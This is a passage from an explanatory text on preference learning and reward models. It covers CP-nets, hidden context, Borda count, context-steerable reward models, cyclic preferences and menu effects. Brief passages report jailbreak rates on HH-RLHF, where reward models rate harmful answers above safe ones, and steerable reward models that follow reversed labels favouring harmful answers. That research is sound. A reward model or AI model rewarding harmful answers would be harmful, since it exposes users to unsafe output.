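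The tables also imply a trade-off that nobody asked the editor about. The editor prefers a sober heading with an ornate opening but not with a plain one. Yet if two leaflets both have sober headings, the one with the plain opening ranks higher, because the headings are the same and the editor prefers plain openings in leaflets. In general, getting a parent right matters more than getting its child right, and whoever draws the arrows should check that the person agrees with that priority.

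We left purpose unranked because the job decides it. It might seem harmless to record the editor as indifferent between leaflets and ghost stories, but Boutilier and colleagues show that this leads to a contradiction. Indifference, other things being equal, means that the editor is indifferent between the two purposes whichever opening we hold fixed. The tables then imply:

leaflet with plain ≻ leaflet with ornate ∼ ghost story with ornate ≻ ghost story with plain ∼ leaflet with plain

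Someone whose preference about openings reverses with the purpose can't be indifferent to the purpose in this strong sense, because an outcome would then be better than itself. Leaving the purpose unranked avoids this contradiction, since the network then doesn't compare leaflets with ghost stories.

CP-nets are compact. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible outcomes, but if no feature has more than two parents, the tables need at most 40 rows. However, CP-nets record only the direction of each preference. If the editor prefers plain openings and, independently, short leaflets, we cannot tell from the network whether the editor would prefer a long leaflet with a plain opening to a short one with an ornate opening. We could tell from conditioned scores, because they also measure how strong each preference is.

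### Hiding the context

Conditioned scores and CP-nets both need a record of the context, which most datasets lack. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects people's verdicts but is not part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they had in mind or the day of the week. The random fluctuations in Thurstone's model also count as hidden context that changes with every judgment.

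A context-free model has to give each option one score anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of being preferred to the others. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited and that the model can assign any scores it needs. Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot.

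The proof rests on a property of maximum-likelihood scores that we met earlier: they predict the right total number of wins for each option. With hats marking the model's predictions, the best fit satisfies, for every option A,

Σ P̂(A over X) = Σ P(A over X), summing over all the other options X.

If A's fitted score is higher than B's, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third option and a better than even chance against B itself, so A's predicted total is higher. Because predicted totals equal actual totals, A's actual total is higher too. The Borda count is this total divided by the number of opponents, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the options in the same order. The proof still works if the fit includes a penalty on large scores.

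### How a third option can change the winner

Suppose that 60% of the verdicts come from leaflets, for which the editor ranks the sentences A, B, C, and 40% come from ghost stories, for which the ranking is B, C, A. C is the overwrought sentence. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the editor's choices always follow the ranking for that context.

| Pair | Leaflet (60%) | Ghost story (40%) | Pooled result |
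|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A wins 60% |
| A and C | A | C | A wins 60% |
| B and C | B | B | B wins 100% |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 0.7. C averages 0.2. B therefore gets the highest score, even though A usually beats B. The fitted model predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time, compared with the observed 60%.

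With C in the data, Borda count ranks B above A because it counts the places between them. A is one place above B for leaflets, which are 60% of cases, but B is two places above A for ghost stories, which are the other 40%, and 40% times two is more than 60% times one. If we remove C, which comes between B and A for ghost stories, B's lead there shrinks to one place and A ranks first.

Comparisons with C determine whether A or B ranks first, even though nobody intends to print C. Once the scores are fixed, a Bradley-Terry model satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the scores depend on which options and which pairs people compared. If the editor had never compared A directly with C, the best-fitting scores would exactly match the 60% rate at which the editor chose A over B, and A would rank first.

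When the hidden context is who the annotator is, Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the 60% comes from one group of annotators and the 40% from another. If the larger group pretends to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5. A stays at 0.6 and now ranks first, which is the result the larger group wanted.

### Comparison with expected utility

A different way to combine contexts is to average each option's score over them, weighting each context by how common it is. This average is the option's expected utility. It depends on how much better one option is than another, and the editor's unwavering verdicts don't show that. Here are two sets of scores that would produce exactly the same verdicts:

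| Sentence | Leaflet score | Ghost story score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if leaflets matter more | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B, if leaflets matter more | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C, if leaflets matter more | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| A, if ghost stories matter more | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, if ghost stories matter more | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| C, if ghost stories matter more | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |

A is the best of the three in one case, perhaps because a confusing leaflet leads to broken legs, and the worst in the other. No method could distinguish the two cases from the verdicts alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, no learning method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

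In the case where leaflets matter more, the Bradley-Terry fit still puts B first, even though the majority favours the option with higher expected utility in every pair. The ranking in that case therefore can't be explained by majorities that care little outvoting minorities that care a lot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe Borda count as an average of percentiles. In each context, we replace an option's utility with the share of options it beats, and we average these shares across contexts. An option that is slightly better than all the others gets the same credit as one that is much better. In their example, most customers of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly benefits the majority and badly harms the students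 who need the money. The researchers don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more, because catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

Under mild conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by expected utility if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Tiredness might add noise of this kind, but purpose does not, because it raises the utility of some sentences and lowers that of others.

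If the context of each choice is recorded, we can estimate score differences within each context from how consistently people choose, then average them across contexts. But this treats consistency as a measure of how much the choice matters. For example, an editor might prefer one comma placement to another 95% of the time and hardly care about the difference.

### Hidden context in a real dataset

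Researchers can observe the effect in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset because its annotators followed two instructions. In about half of the comparisons they chose the more helpful answer, and in the rest the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, without marking which instruction applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

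| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness verdicts | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, instruction hidden | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. A harmful answer often does what the user asked, so the helpfulness verdicts can give it a high score.

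As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something missing from the data. In one version, the answers' observable features accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness verdicts alone, 77% when it learned from harmlessness verdicts alone, and only 53% when it learned from both. The models can therefore detect that hidden context is present without labels for it. Judging answers by the bottom of their range cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This policy is cautious, but it does not reveal the missing context. If such a model assigned wide ranges to both of our editor's sentences, we would learn that their value varies but not which one to print in a leaflet.

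### Choosing a context first

Pitis and colleagues suggest making the context explicit by first choosing a context and then judging the answers within it. A person can state the context, or a model can infer it from the prompt. The researchers regard a prompt as a partial description of what someone intends. "Write an opening about the cellar stairs," for example, could mean the opening of a leaflet, a ghost story or many other things.

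They derive a bound on the error that this procedure can make. Let Δ be the true difference between two answers' scores for a given prompt, Δ(z) the difference in context z, and p(z) the probability that z is the context behind the prompt. Hats mark the model's estimates. If we take expected utility as the target, then, summing over contexts,

Δ = Σ p(z)·Δ(z) and Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z)·Δ̂(z)

We subtract the two equations, then add and subtract Σ p(z)·Δ̂(z) on the right, which gives

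Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)·[Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z)·[p(z) − p̂(z)]

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|

On the right, the sum that begins with p(z) is the prediction error, which comes from misjudging the answers within a context. The sum that begins with |Δ̂(z)| is the inference error, which comes from misjudging how likely each context is. Misjudging a context's probability adds a lot to the inference error only if the model scores the two answers very differently in that context.

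Suppose the request for an opening comes from a leaflet writer with probability 0.6 and a ghost story writer with probability 0.4, and that A's true advantage over B is 3 for the leaflet and −2 for the ghost story. The true difference is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. A model that puts the probabilities at 0.5 each and the advantages at 2.5 and −2 estimates the difference as 0.25, an error of 0.75. Of this, 0.3 is prediction error and 0.45 is inference error. Both errors lower the estimate, so the bound is exact. If one raised the estimate and the other lowered it, the actual error would be smaller than the bound.

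If the context is certain and the model uses a single guess, the inference error is how much the estimated advantage differs between the true context and the guess. Mistaking a safety leaflet for a safety poster causes almost no error, because the plain sentence has a similar estimated advantage in both. Mistaking the leaflet for a ghost story changes the estimated advantage by 4.5.

At one extreme, we use no context, so there is nothing to infer and all the error is prediction error, as in an ordinary reward model. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred answer is A". Judging the answers would then be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible answers, in which case annotators' time might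 be better spent describing contexts than ranking answers to vague prompts.

The bound shows where errors come from, but it doesn't establish that two steps beat one. Whether splitting the task reduces the total error depends on how well models guess the context and how well they judge within it.

### The preference-reversal dataset

Pitis and colleagues built the dataset introduced earlier to measure how well models judge within a context. Every verdict in it reverses in some other reasonable context. It has 10,167 paired comparisons for training and 1,000 for testing. In one version, the context is a criterion, such as a formal tone that emphasises technical detail. In the other, it is a scenario, such as a marketing manager preparing a product launch, and the model has to work out what that person would want.

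Without the context, every model they tested agreed with the labels between 49% and 52% of the time, which is chance. An ordinary dataset would have been a much weaker test. On Preference Bench, an earlier dataset with stated contexts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85% without the context and 86% with it, because one answer was usually better anyway. On the reversal dataset, the context made a large difference:

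| Judge | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model after training on the dataset | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 comparisons | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The trained model's scores may overstate its skill. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts, answers and labels, so a model can beat the human judges by learning how GPT-4 Turbo constructs its examples. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test because other researchers made it, and its right answers also depend on a stated context. Training on the reversal data raised accuracy there from 68% to 79%, so some of the skill carried over, but less than the table suggests.

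Pitis and colleagues also tested contexts that contradict normal standards. In Preference Bench, they added an instruction to rate poor answers highly because the goal was to collect bad examples. A model that followed the instruction would agree with the original verdicts much less than half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with 87% of them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 31%, and the model trained on the reversal data with 29%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the same instruction reduced the trained model's agreement only to 52%. A model can therefore appear to use context while mostly relying on a general standard of quality.

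Inferring the context proved harder than using it. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each Arena vote from the prompt and the two answers, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 could also see the visitor's vote, accuracy rose to 91%. The larger gain might mean that the right context explains most votes, but a context written with knowledge of the vote may simply reveal it, as in the extreme case above.

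A person's past verdicts are a more legitimate source. In the profile experiment described earlier, the average results conceal large differences between the simulated users:

| Simulated user | No profile | From 2 verdicts | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 68% | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| 3 | 31% | 56% | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| 4 | 37% | 51% | 68% | 76% | 80% |
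| 5 | 53% | 57% | 60% | 61% | 67% |

The model's default assumptions suited user 2 and were wrong for users 3 and 4, who gained the most. User 5 remained hard to predict even with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo had supplied these users' verdicts, but when it later scored the same answers with the same profiles, it matched only 74% of its own earlier verdicts on average. Some of the remaining error may therefore be noise in the simulated users' choices.

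### Steerable reward models

The models in these tests date from 2024, but *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports similar weaknesses. Language models wrote four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 prompts. For each answer, a language model then rewrote the prompt to make that answer the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, one version of the prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. Among 24 reward models, the best at comparing pairs chose correctly 70% of the time. The best at picking from all four answers was right 49% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

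These prompts state what the user wants. A steerable reward model can instead take a list of past verdicts as context and score new answers accordingly. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained one that keeps the Bradley-Terry form, so its output is a score u(c, A) conditioned on the list of verdicts c. On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model with fixed scores reached 70.2%, so steering brought little advantage on conventional questions. Steering helped when the researchers reversed the example labels to favour harmful or dishonest answers. The model then followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which a model with fixed scores can't do.

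Hong and colleagues also tested whether the model could reflect mixed preferences. If 30% of the example verdicts are reversed, the model should give the reversed verdict on about 30% of new pairs. On a set of moral dilemmas, with 64 examples, it missed the target by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Much of this ability came from a training penalty that discourages extreme confidence. In a separate test with 32 examples, adding the penalty to a plain Bradley-Terry version reduced the average miss from 26 points to 10.

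Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, got a much less encouraging result from a similar reversal. They gave reward models a user's past comparisons, then swapped the labels so that every answer the user had preferred appeared as rejected. Of the predictions that had been correct, 86% stayed the same. The examples did affect the models, raising one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. But the models apparently used clues from the content, such as the kinds of questions the user had asked, and made little use of which answer the user preferred.

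The two results may differ because the tasks were different. Hong and colleagues reversed a broad standard, such as safety, that all the examples shared. An individual's tastes are less obvious, and the user's questions may reveal enough about them that the verdicts seem unnecessary. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose using each past verdict to adjust a small set of the model's weights, raising the score of answers like the preferred one and lowering the score of answers like the rejected one. Swapping the labels then reverses the adjustment. Their method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best alternatives.

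Other researchers have worked on the training data. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) takes an answer that failed to do what a prompt asked and pairs it with a new prompt that describes what the answer did achieve. The same two answers then appear in the data under both prompts, with opposite verdicts. The reversed verdicts helped most when the new prompt accurately described the failed answer. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) check whether a criterion matters in a given context before building comparisons around it. Citing primary sources, for example, is irrelevant to most creative writing. One AI judge scores how well each answer meets the criterion, and another scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. The researchers keep the context only if answers that meet the criterion also score clearly higher overall. A language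 model trained on 20,000 of these comparisons scored 86.3% on a test of following instructions, against 84.5% for the same model trained on 35,000 human comparisons.

A system can also give a known preference too much weight. *PairPref* (2026) tests language models on pairs of situations, one in which a remembered preference should guide the answer and one in which it shouldn't. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. When this user needed to choose from what was available and the only coffee came from an urn, a model told them to skip it and visit another shop later. The models selected the right reply in both situations for 24% to 66% of the pairs, but when they had to write their own replies, they succeeded in both for 4% to 18%. The usual mistake was to apply the preference in both situations, and it was just as common for pairs on which the same model had selected both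 replies correctly.

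## Verdicts that depend on the options being compared

A score conditioned on context can rank the plain sentence first for leaflets and last for ghost stories, but it still gives each sentence a single score within each context. Some verdicts don't fit a single score, because the same editor, choosing for the same purpose, may judge a sentence differently depending on the alternatives. Comparing it with a different sentence can make different features stand out, and adding a third option can change how the editor sees the first two.

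Suppose the editor has three new drafts for the guidebook's opening and rates each from 1 to 3 on three features:

| Draft | Clarity | Atmosphere | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The editor judges each pair on the feature where the two drafts differ most. D and E differ by two points on clarity and by one point on everything else, so D wins on clarity. E beats F on atmosphere, and F beats D on rhythm. These choices form a cycle, even though the ratings and the editor's rule stayed the same. Giving each draft a single score cannot reproduce this cycle.

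### Salient features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turn this kind of rule into a statistical model. Each option has known features, each feature k has a fixed weight w(k), and a selection rule decides which features count for a given pair:

log-odds of X over Y = Σ w(k) · [X's value on k − Y's value on k], summing over the selected features only

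Their rule selects the features with the largest variance within the pair, meaning those on which the two options differ most. The modeller decides how many to select. If every feature counts, this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which an option's score is the weighted sum of its features. If only one counts and all the weights are 1, the log-odds are 2 for each step of our cycle, so the editor prefers D to E 88% of the time, and likewise E to F and F to D. If all three features count, every draft totals 6 and every choice is 50-50. Bower and Balzano treat the ranking by all the features as the true one, and comparisons of isolated pairs as distorting it.

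Bower and Balzano's motivating example comes from a survey in which people judged which of two voting districts had the more compact shape. One district beat a second in 100% of comparisons, and the second beat a third in 67%, but the first beat the third in only 70%. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the last figure should have been 100%. They suggest that an irregular outline stands out in some pairs, while in others the districts look so alike that people have to weigh all their features.

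A weakness of the rule is that it depends on the units. If our editor rated clarity out of 30 instead of 3, clarity would always show the largest difference and the cycle would disappear. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also fitted this rule to four sets of human choices, including one about voting districts, and it did no better than Bradley-Terry on any of them. A model by Tomlinson and Benson, which keeps every feature but lets the weights shift with the average features of the options on offer, did better on all four. This suggests that comparisons change what people attend to, but that people rarely ignore everything except the biggest differences.

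### Scoring pairs instead of options

Other models don't need known features. In 2016 the computer scientists Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model for predicting matches between players. Each option has two lists of numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for vulnerability:

log-odds of X over Y = blade(X) · chest(Y) − blade(Y) · chest(X)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of the pair score, so P(X over Y) and P(Y over X) still add up to 1. A pair score whose sign reverses this way is called skew-symmetric.

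If each list has one entry, an option is a point (x₁, x₂) on a plane, and the formula becomes x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. X then beats Y if the shorter turn from X to Y around the origin is anticlockwise. Three drafts spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin form a cycle, and a radius of 1.52 gives the log-odds of 2 in our example.

The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of formula, but a language model computes the coordinates from the prompt and the answer, so it can handle answers that nobody has compared yet. If x₂ is 1 for every option, the formula reduces to x₁ − y₁, which is Bradley-Terry. With enough coordinates, the formula can reproduce any table of pairwise log-odds. To compare 100 answers with one another, the language model processes each answer only once, whereas a model that reads two answers together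 would have to process 4,950 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on a dataset containing cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. This confirms that the formula can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences often contain them. On the Chatbot Arena votes, a model with coordinates barely improved predictions.

The formula also makes some simple patterns hard to represent. Suppose the editor writes a fourth draft that beats D, E and F. On the plane, the members of a cycle surround the centre, so wherever we put the new draft, at least one of them will beat it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra coordinates help, but that for any fixed number of coordinates there is some cycle that leaves no room for an overall winner. They therefore add ordinary scores back in:

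log-odds of X over Y = s(X) − s(Y) + skew-symmetric score of X and Y

An option now needs only a high s to win overall. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, this combination beat both of its components, by 1.23% with one small language model.

Larger gains have appeared in training, though probably not because of cycles. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a general preference model as its reward, treating each pair of coordinates as a separate aspect of quality. After an adjustment for length, a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model 56.5% of the time, against 41.9% with a Bradley-Terry reward of the same size. But when they used two older training methods, each with reward models of two sizes, replacing Bradley-Terry with the general preference model lowered the adjusted figure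 in all four cases. The gain therefore seems to come from keeping the aspects separate during training.

### The loop test

We can check whether single scores fail before choosing a replacement. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the test as a theorem: a set of single scores reproduces the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared options. For three options, this means:

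log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

If scores exist, the sum is [s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)], which is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, scores exist. We can construct them by giving A a score of zero and working outwards, using the log-odds of each comparison to score the next option. Two routes to the same option form a loop, so they give it the same score. For three options, the zero-sum condition is the product rule in logarithms. If every pair has been compared, checking all loops of three options is enough.

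For D, E and F the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the verdicts clearly fail. But verdicts can also fail without a cycle. In an earlier example, the editor preferred A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B to C in 30 of 40, and A to C in 15 of 20. The odds are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the sum of the log odds is 0.69 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 0.69, even though the majority verdicts still rank the sentences A, B, C.

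With real data the sum is rarely exactly zero, so we need to know how large it could be by chance. The variance of an estimated log-odds is roughly 1/wins + 1/losses. The variances for these three pairs are 0.15, 0.13 and 0.27. They add up to 0.55, so the standard error of the sum is 0.74. The editor's sum of 0.69 is smaller than that, so these 90 verdicts are compatible with single scores. If the proportions stayed the same, we would need more than 400 verdicts to put the sum two standard errors from zero.

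We can also measure how much of a pattern the scores don't capture. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use the fact that a complete table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into differences between scores and a remainder that runs around loops. In a triangle, the remainder on each side is a third of the loop sum, here 0.23. Removing it leaves 0.46 for A over B, 0.87 for B over C and 1.33 for A over C, so the first two now add up to the third. For D, E and F, removing the remainder leaves zero for every pair.

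We can't tell from a failed loop test why the scores failed. Xing shows that uneven attention is enough to cause the failure. Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. The editor might then prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. Every majority is correct, but the loop sum is about 2, and a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks B above A because B beats C so often. We saw the same kind of reversal with hidden purposes, but here one editor has one ranking.

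Xing also found loop sums in the Chatbot Arena votes that exceed sampling noise. The unusually decisive votes between related language models would also produce such sums, so the finding doesn't establish that visitors' preferences are cyclic.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. One experiment used five gambles:

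| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| 2 | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| 3 | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| 4 | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| 5 | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a shaded part of a wheel, without a number. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked almost equally likely to win, and Tversky expected people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between gambles 1 and 5 was easy to see, so people might instead choose the one more likely to win. People who choose this way are following a lexicographic semiorder, a rule under which they compare options on one feature and use another only when the difference on the first is too small.

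Tversky gave 18 students a preliminary test and kept the eight who showed some sign of intransitive choice. Each then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five sessions. One participant preferred gamble 1 to 2 in 75% of choices, 2 to 3 in 85%, 3 to 4 in 80% and 4 to 5 in 85%, but preferred 1 to 5 in only 15%. The experiment was meant to show that such patterns exist. It can't be used to estimate how common they are, because Tversky kept only students who had already shown signs of them.

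Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even this doesn't follow from a cycle among majority choices. Suppose our editor's ranking is D, E, F on a third of days, E, F, D on another third, and F, D, E on the rest. The editor then prefers D to E on two-thirds of days, E to F on two-thirds, and F to D on two-thirds. The majorities form a cycle, although the editor's ranking is transitive every day.

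Shifting rankings can't produce every cycle, however. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three verdicts in a three-step cycle. Averaged over any mixture of rankings, the three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2:

P(D over E) + P(E over F) + P(F over D) ≤ 2

In our salient-features example they add up to 2.64, which rules out shifting rankings. For a cycle of five gambles the limit is 4, and the sum for Tversky's participant is 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 4.10. With 20 choices per pair the standard error is about 0.19, so chance could easily explain this one sum's excess of 0.10.

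Regenwetter and his co-authors tested limits of this kind on Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. Many of the studies had been designed to produce intransitive choices, but their results were consistent with shifting transitive rankings. In a new experiment, 18 people chose between pairs of gambles drawn from three sets of five, judging each pair 20 times. Shifting rankings again accounted for most people's choices.

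The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that proportions can also hide intransitive preferences. An editor might prefer D to E, E to F and F to D on half of all days, and have the reverse preferences on the other half. Every pair would then come out at 50%, well within the limits, although the editor's preferences are cyclic every day. To detect this, we would have to check which verdicts occur together in one sitting, and whether the same combination recurs.

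Birnbaum did not find much support for Tversky's rule either. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because the statistical analysis didn't allow for participants having different true preference orders. In three later tests, Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. The two camps disagree about method, but both think Tversky's pattern is uncommon. Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare explanations of this pattern in which an advantage on one feature can make up for a disadvantage on another with explanations in which it can't.

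I think the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that an editor's taste contains a stable cycle. They would need many repeated verdicts from that one editor, because verdicts pooled across editors can form a cycle even if each editor has a fixed ranking.

### Three effects of a third option

Cycles involve only choices between pairs, but researchers have also described three ways that adding an option changes how people choose between the existing ones. In the examples, A is the plain sentence, B the ornate one and C the overwrought one.

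| Effect | Option added | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A close rival to one option | The option it resembles loses the most | A second ornate sentence takes choices from B and few from A |
| Attraction | A version clearly worse than one option but not the other | The better version gains | A copy of B with a clumsy phrase makes B more popular |
| Compromise | An extreme option that puts an existing one in the middle | The middle option gains | C makes B look like the moderate choice |

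Debreu's two recordings of Beethoven are an example of the similarity effect. De Peuter and colleagues illustrate the attraction effect with a hypothetical choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, where 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. They then add a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee. If 40% now choose London with coffee, adding an option that hardly anyone wants has made that trip more popular.

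Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported a well-known case of the compromise effect in *Choice in Context* (1992). People choosing between cameras priced at $170 and $240 split evenly. When a $470 camera was also available, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive.

All three effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but hidden contexts can explain only some of them. Suppose each choice comes from a fixed ranking, which may vary with the person, the purpose or the day. Adding an option can displace an existing one from the top of a ranking, but can never move an existing one to the top. The share of every existing option must therefore fall or stay the same, a condition called regularity. A similarity effect satisfies regularity, since the near-copy only takes choices away. London's rise from 30% to 40% violates it, so no mixture of fixed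 rankings can explain that rise. The middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% would violate it too, but with only about a hundred people in each group, that rise could be chance. The change in the middle camera's odds over the cheapest one, from even to more than 2 to 1, is much less likely to be chance.

### The dispute over the attraction effect

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 students to choose among products in six categories, such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy that was worse than one product but not the other raised that product's share by roughly nine percentage points on average. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one. Researchers later reported the effect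 in many other settings.

In 2014, two papers in the same journal questioned how far the attraction effect extends. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect mainly when numbers described every attribute. It usually did not appear when people could see or taste at least one attribute, as when they tried a drink instead of reading its quality rating. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn tried 91 times to produce the effect, many of those times with products described in words or pictures, and got a reliable effect in 11 of the attempts.

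Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and not to have a strong prior preference between the other two options. Those conditions are plausible, and a test that violates them is weak evidence about the original finding. But they also mean that the effect may be rare outside experiments, where people often have strong preferences and products are seldom offered alongside an inferior version.

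Studies of perception have also had mixed results. In 2013 Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues reported all three effects when people judged which rectangle had the largest area, a task with no prices or quality ratings. In 2018 Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling found that changing how the shapes were presented could reverse the attraction effect, so that the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled.

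This makes the attraction effect hard to predict for our editor. The results with words and pictures are probably more relevant than those with numbers, because the editor is comparing sentences. A clumsy copy of B might make B look polished, or it might put the editor off ornate sentences altogether.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model of the similarity effect. An aspect is a property that an option either has or lacks. In the model, a person picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, because they can't eliminate anything.

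Suppose A is clear and B is atmospheric, and each quality has a weight of 1. The editor then chooses each half the time. Suppose B′ is a copy of B with a slightly better verb, and that improvement has a weight of 0.1. B and B′ differ only in the verb, so the editor always chooses B′ over B. But the editor chooses B′ over A with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. Savage's story of the bicycles and the pony shows the same pattern.

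When all three are available, the editor starts with clarity 48% of the time and chooses A. Otherwise the editor starts with atmosphere or the verb, and chooses B′ in either case. Adding B′ therefore reduces A's share only from 50% to 48%, while B's falls from 50% to zero.

The model can't produce an attraction effect. Each random order of aspects amounts to a fixed ranking, so regularity always holds. It can't produce cycles among majority choices either, because Tversky proved that its choice probabilities satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. It can also need a lot of data, since any group of options might share an aspect and each group may need its own weight. Ten options form 1,022 groups, not counting the empty group and the full set.

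### Pushes and pulls between options

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a model that covers all three effects. An option has no fixed score. Instead, every other option on the menu pushes its score up or down:

score of X on menu S = Σ u(X, Z), summing over the other options Z in S

The chance of choosing X from S then follows Luce's formula, with v equal to e raised to this score. The model assumes that the options' effects on each other's scores add up, so C changes B's score by the same amount whatever else is available.

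It is easier to follow with multipliers, m(X, Z) = e^u(X,Z). Here are two possible sets for our editor's guidebook sentences:

| Multiplier | No menu effect | C helps B |
|---|---|---|
| On A from B | 2 | 2 |
| On A from C | 6 | 3 |
| On B from A | 1 | 1 |
| On B from C | 6 | 12 |
| On C from A | 1 | 0.5 |
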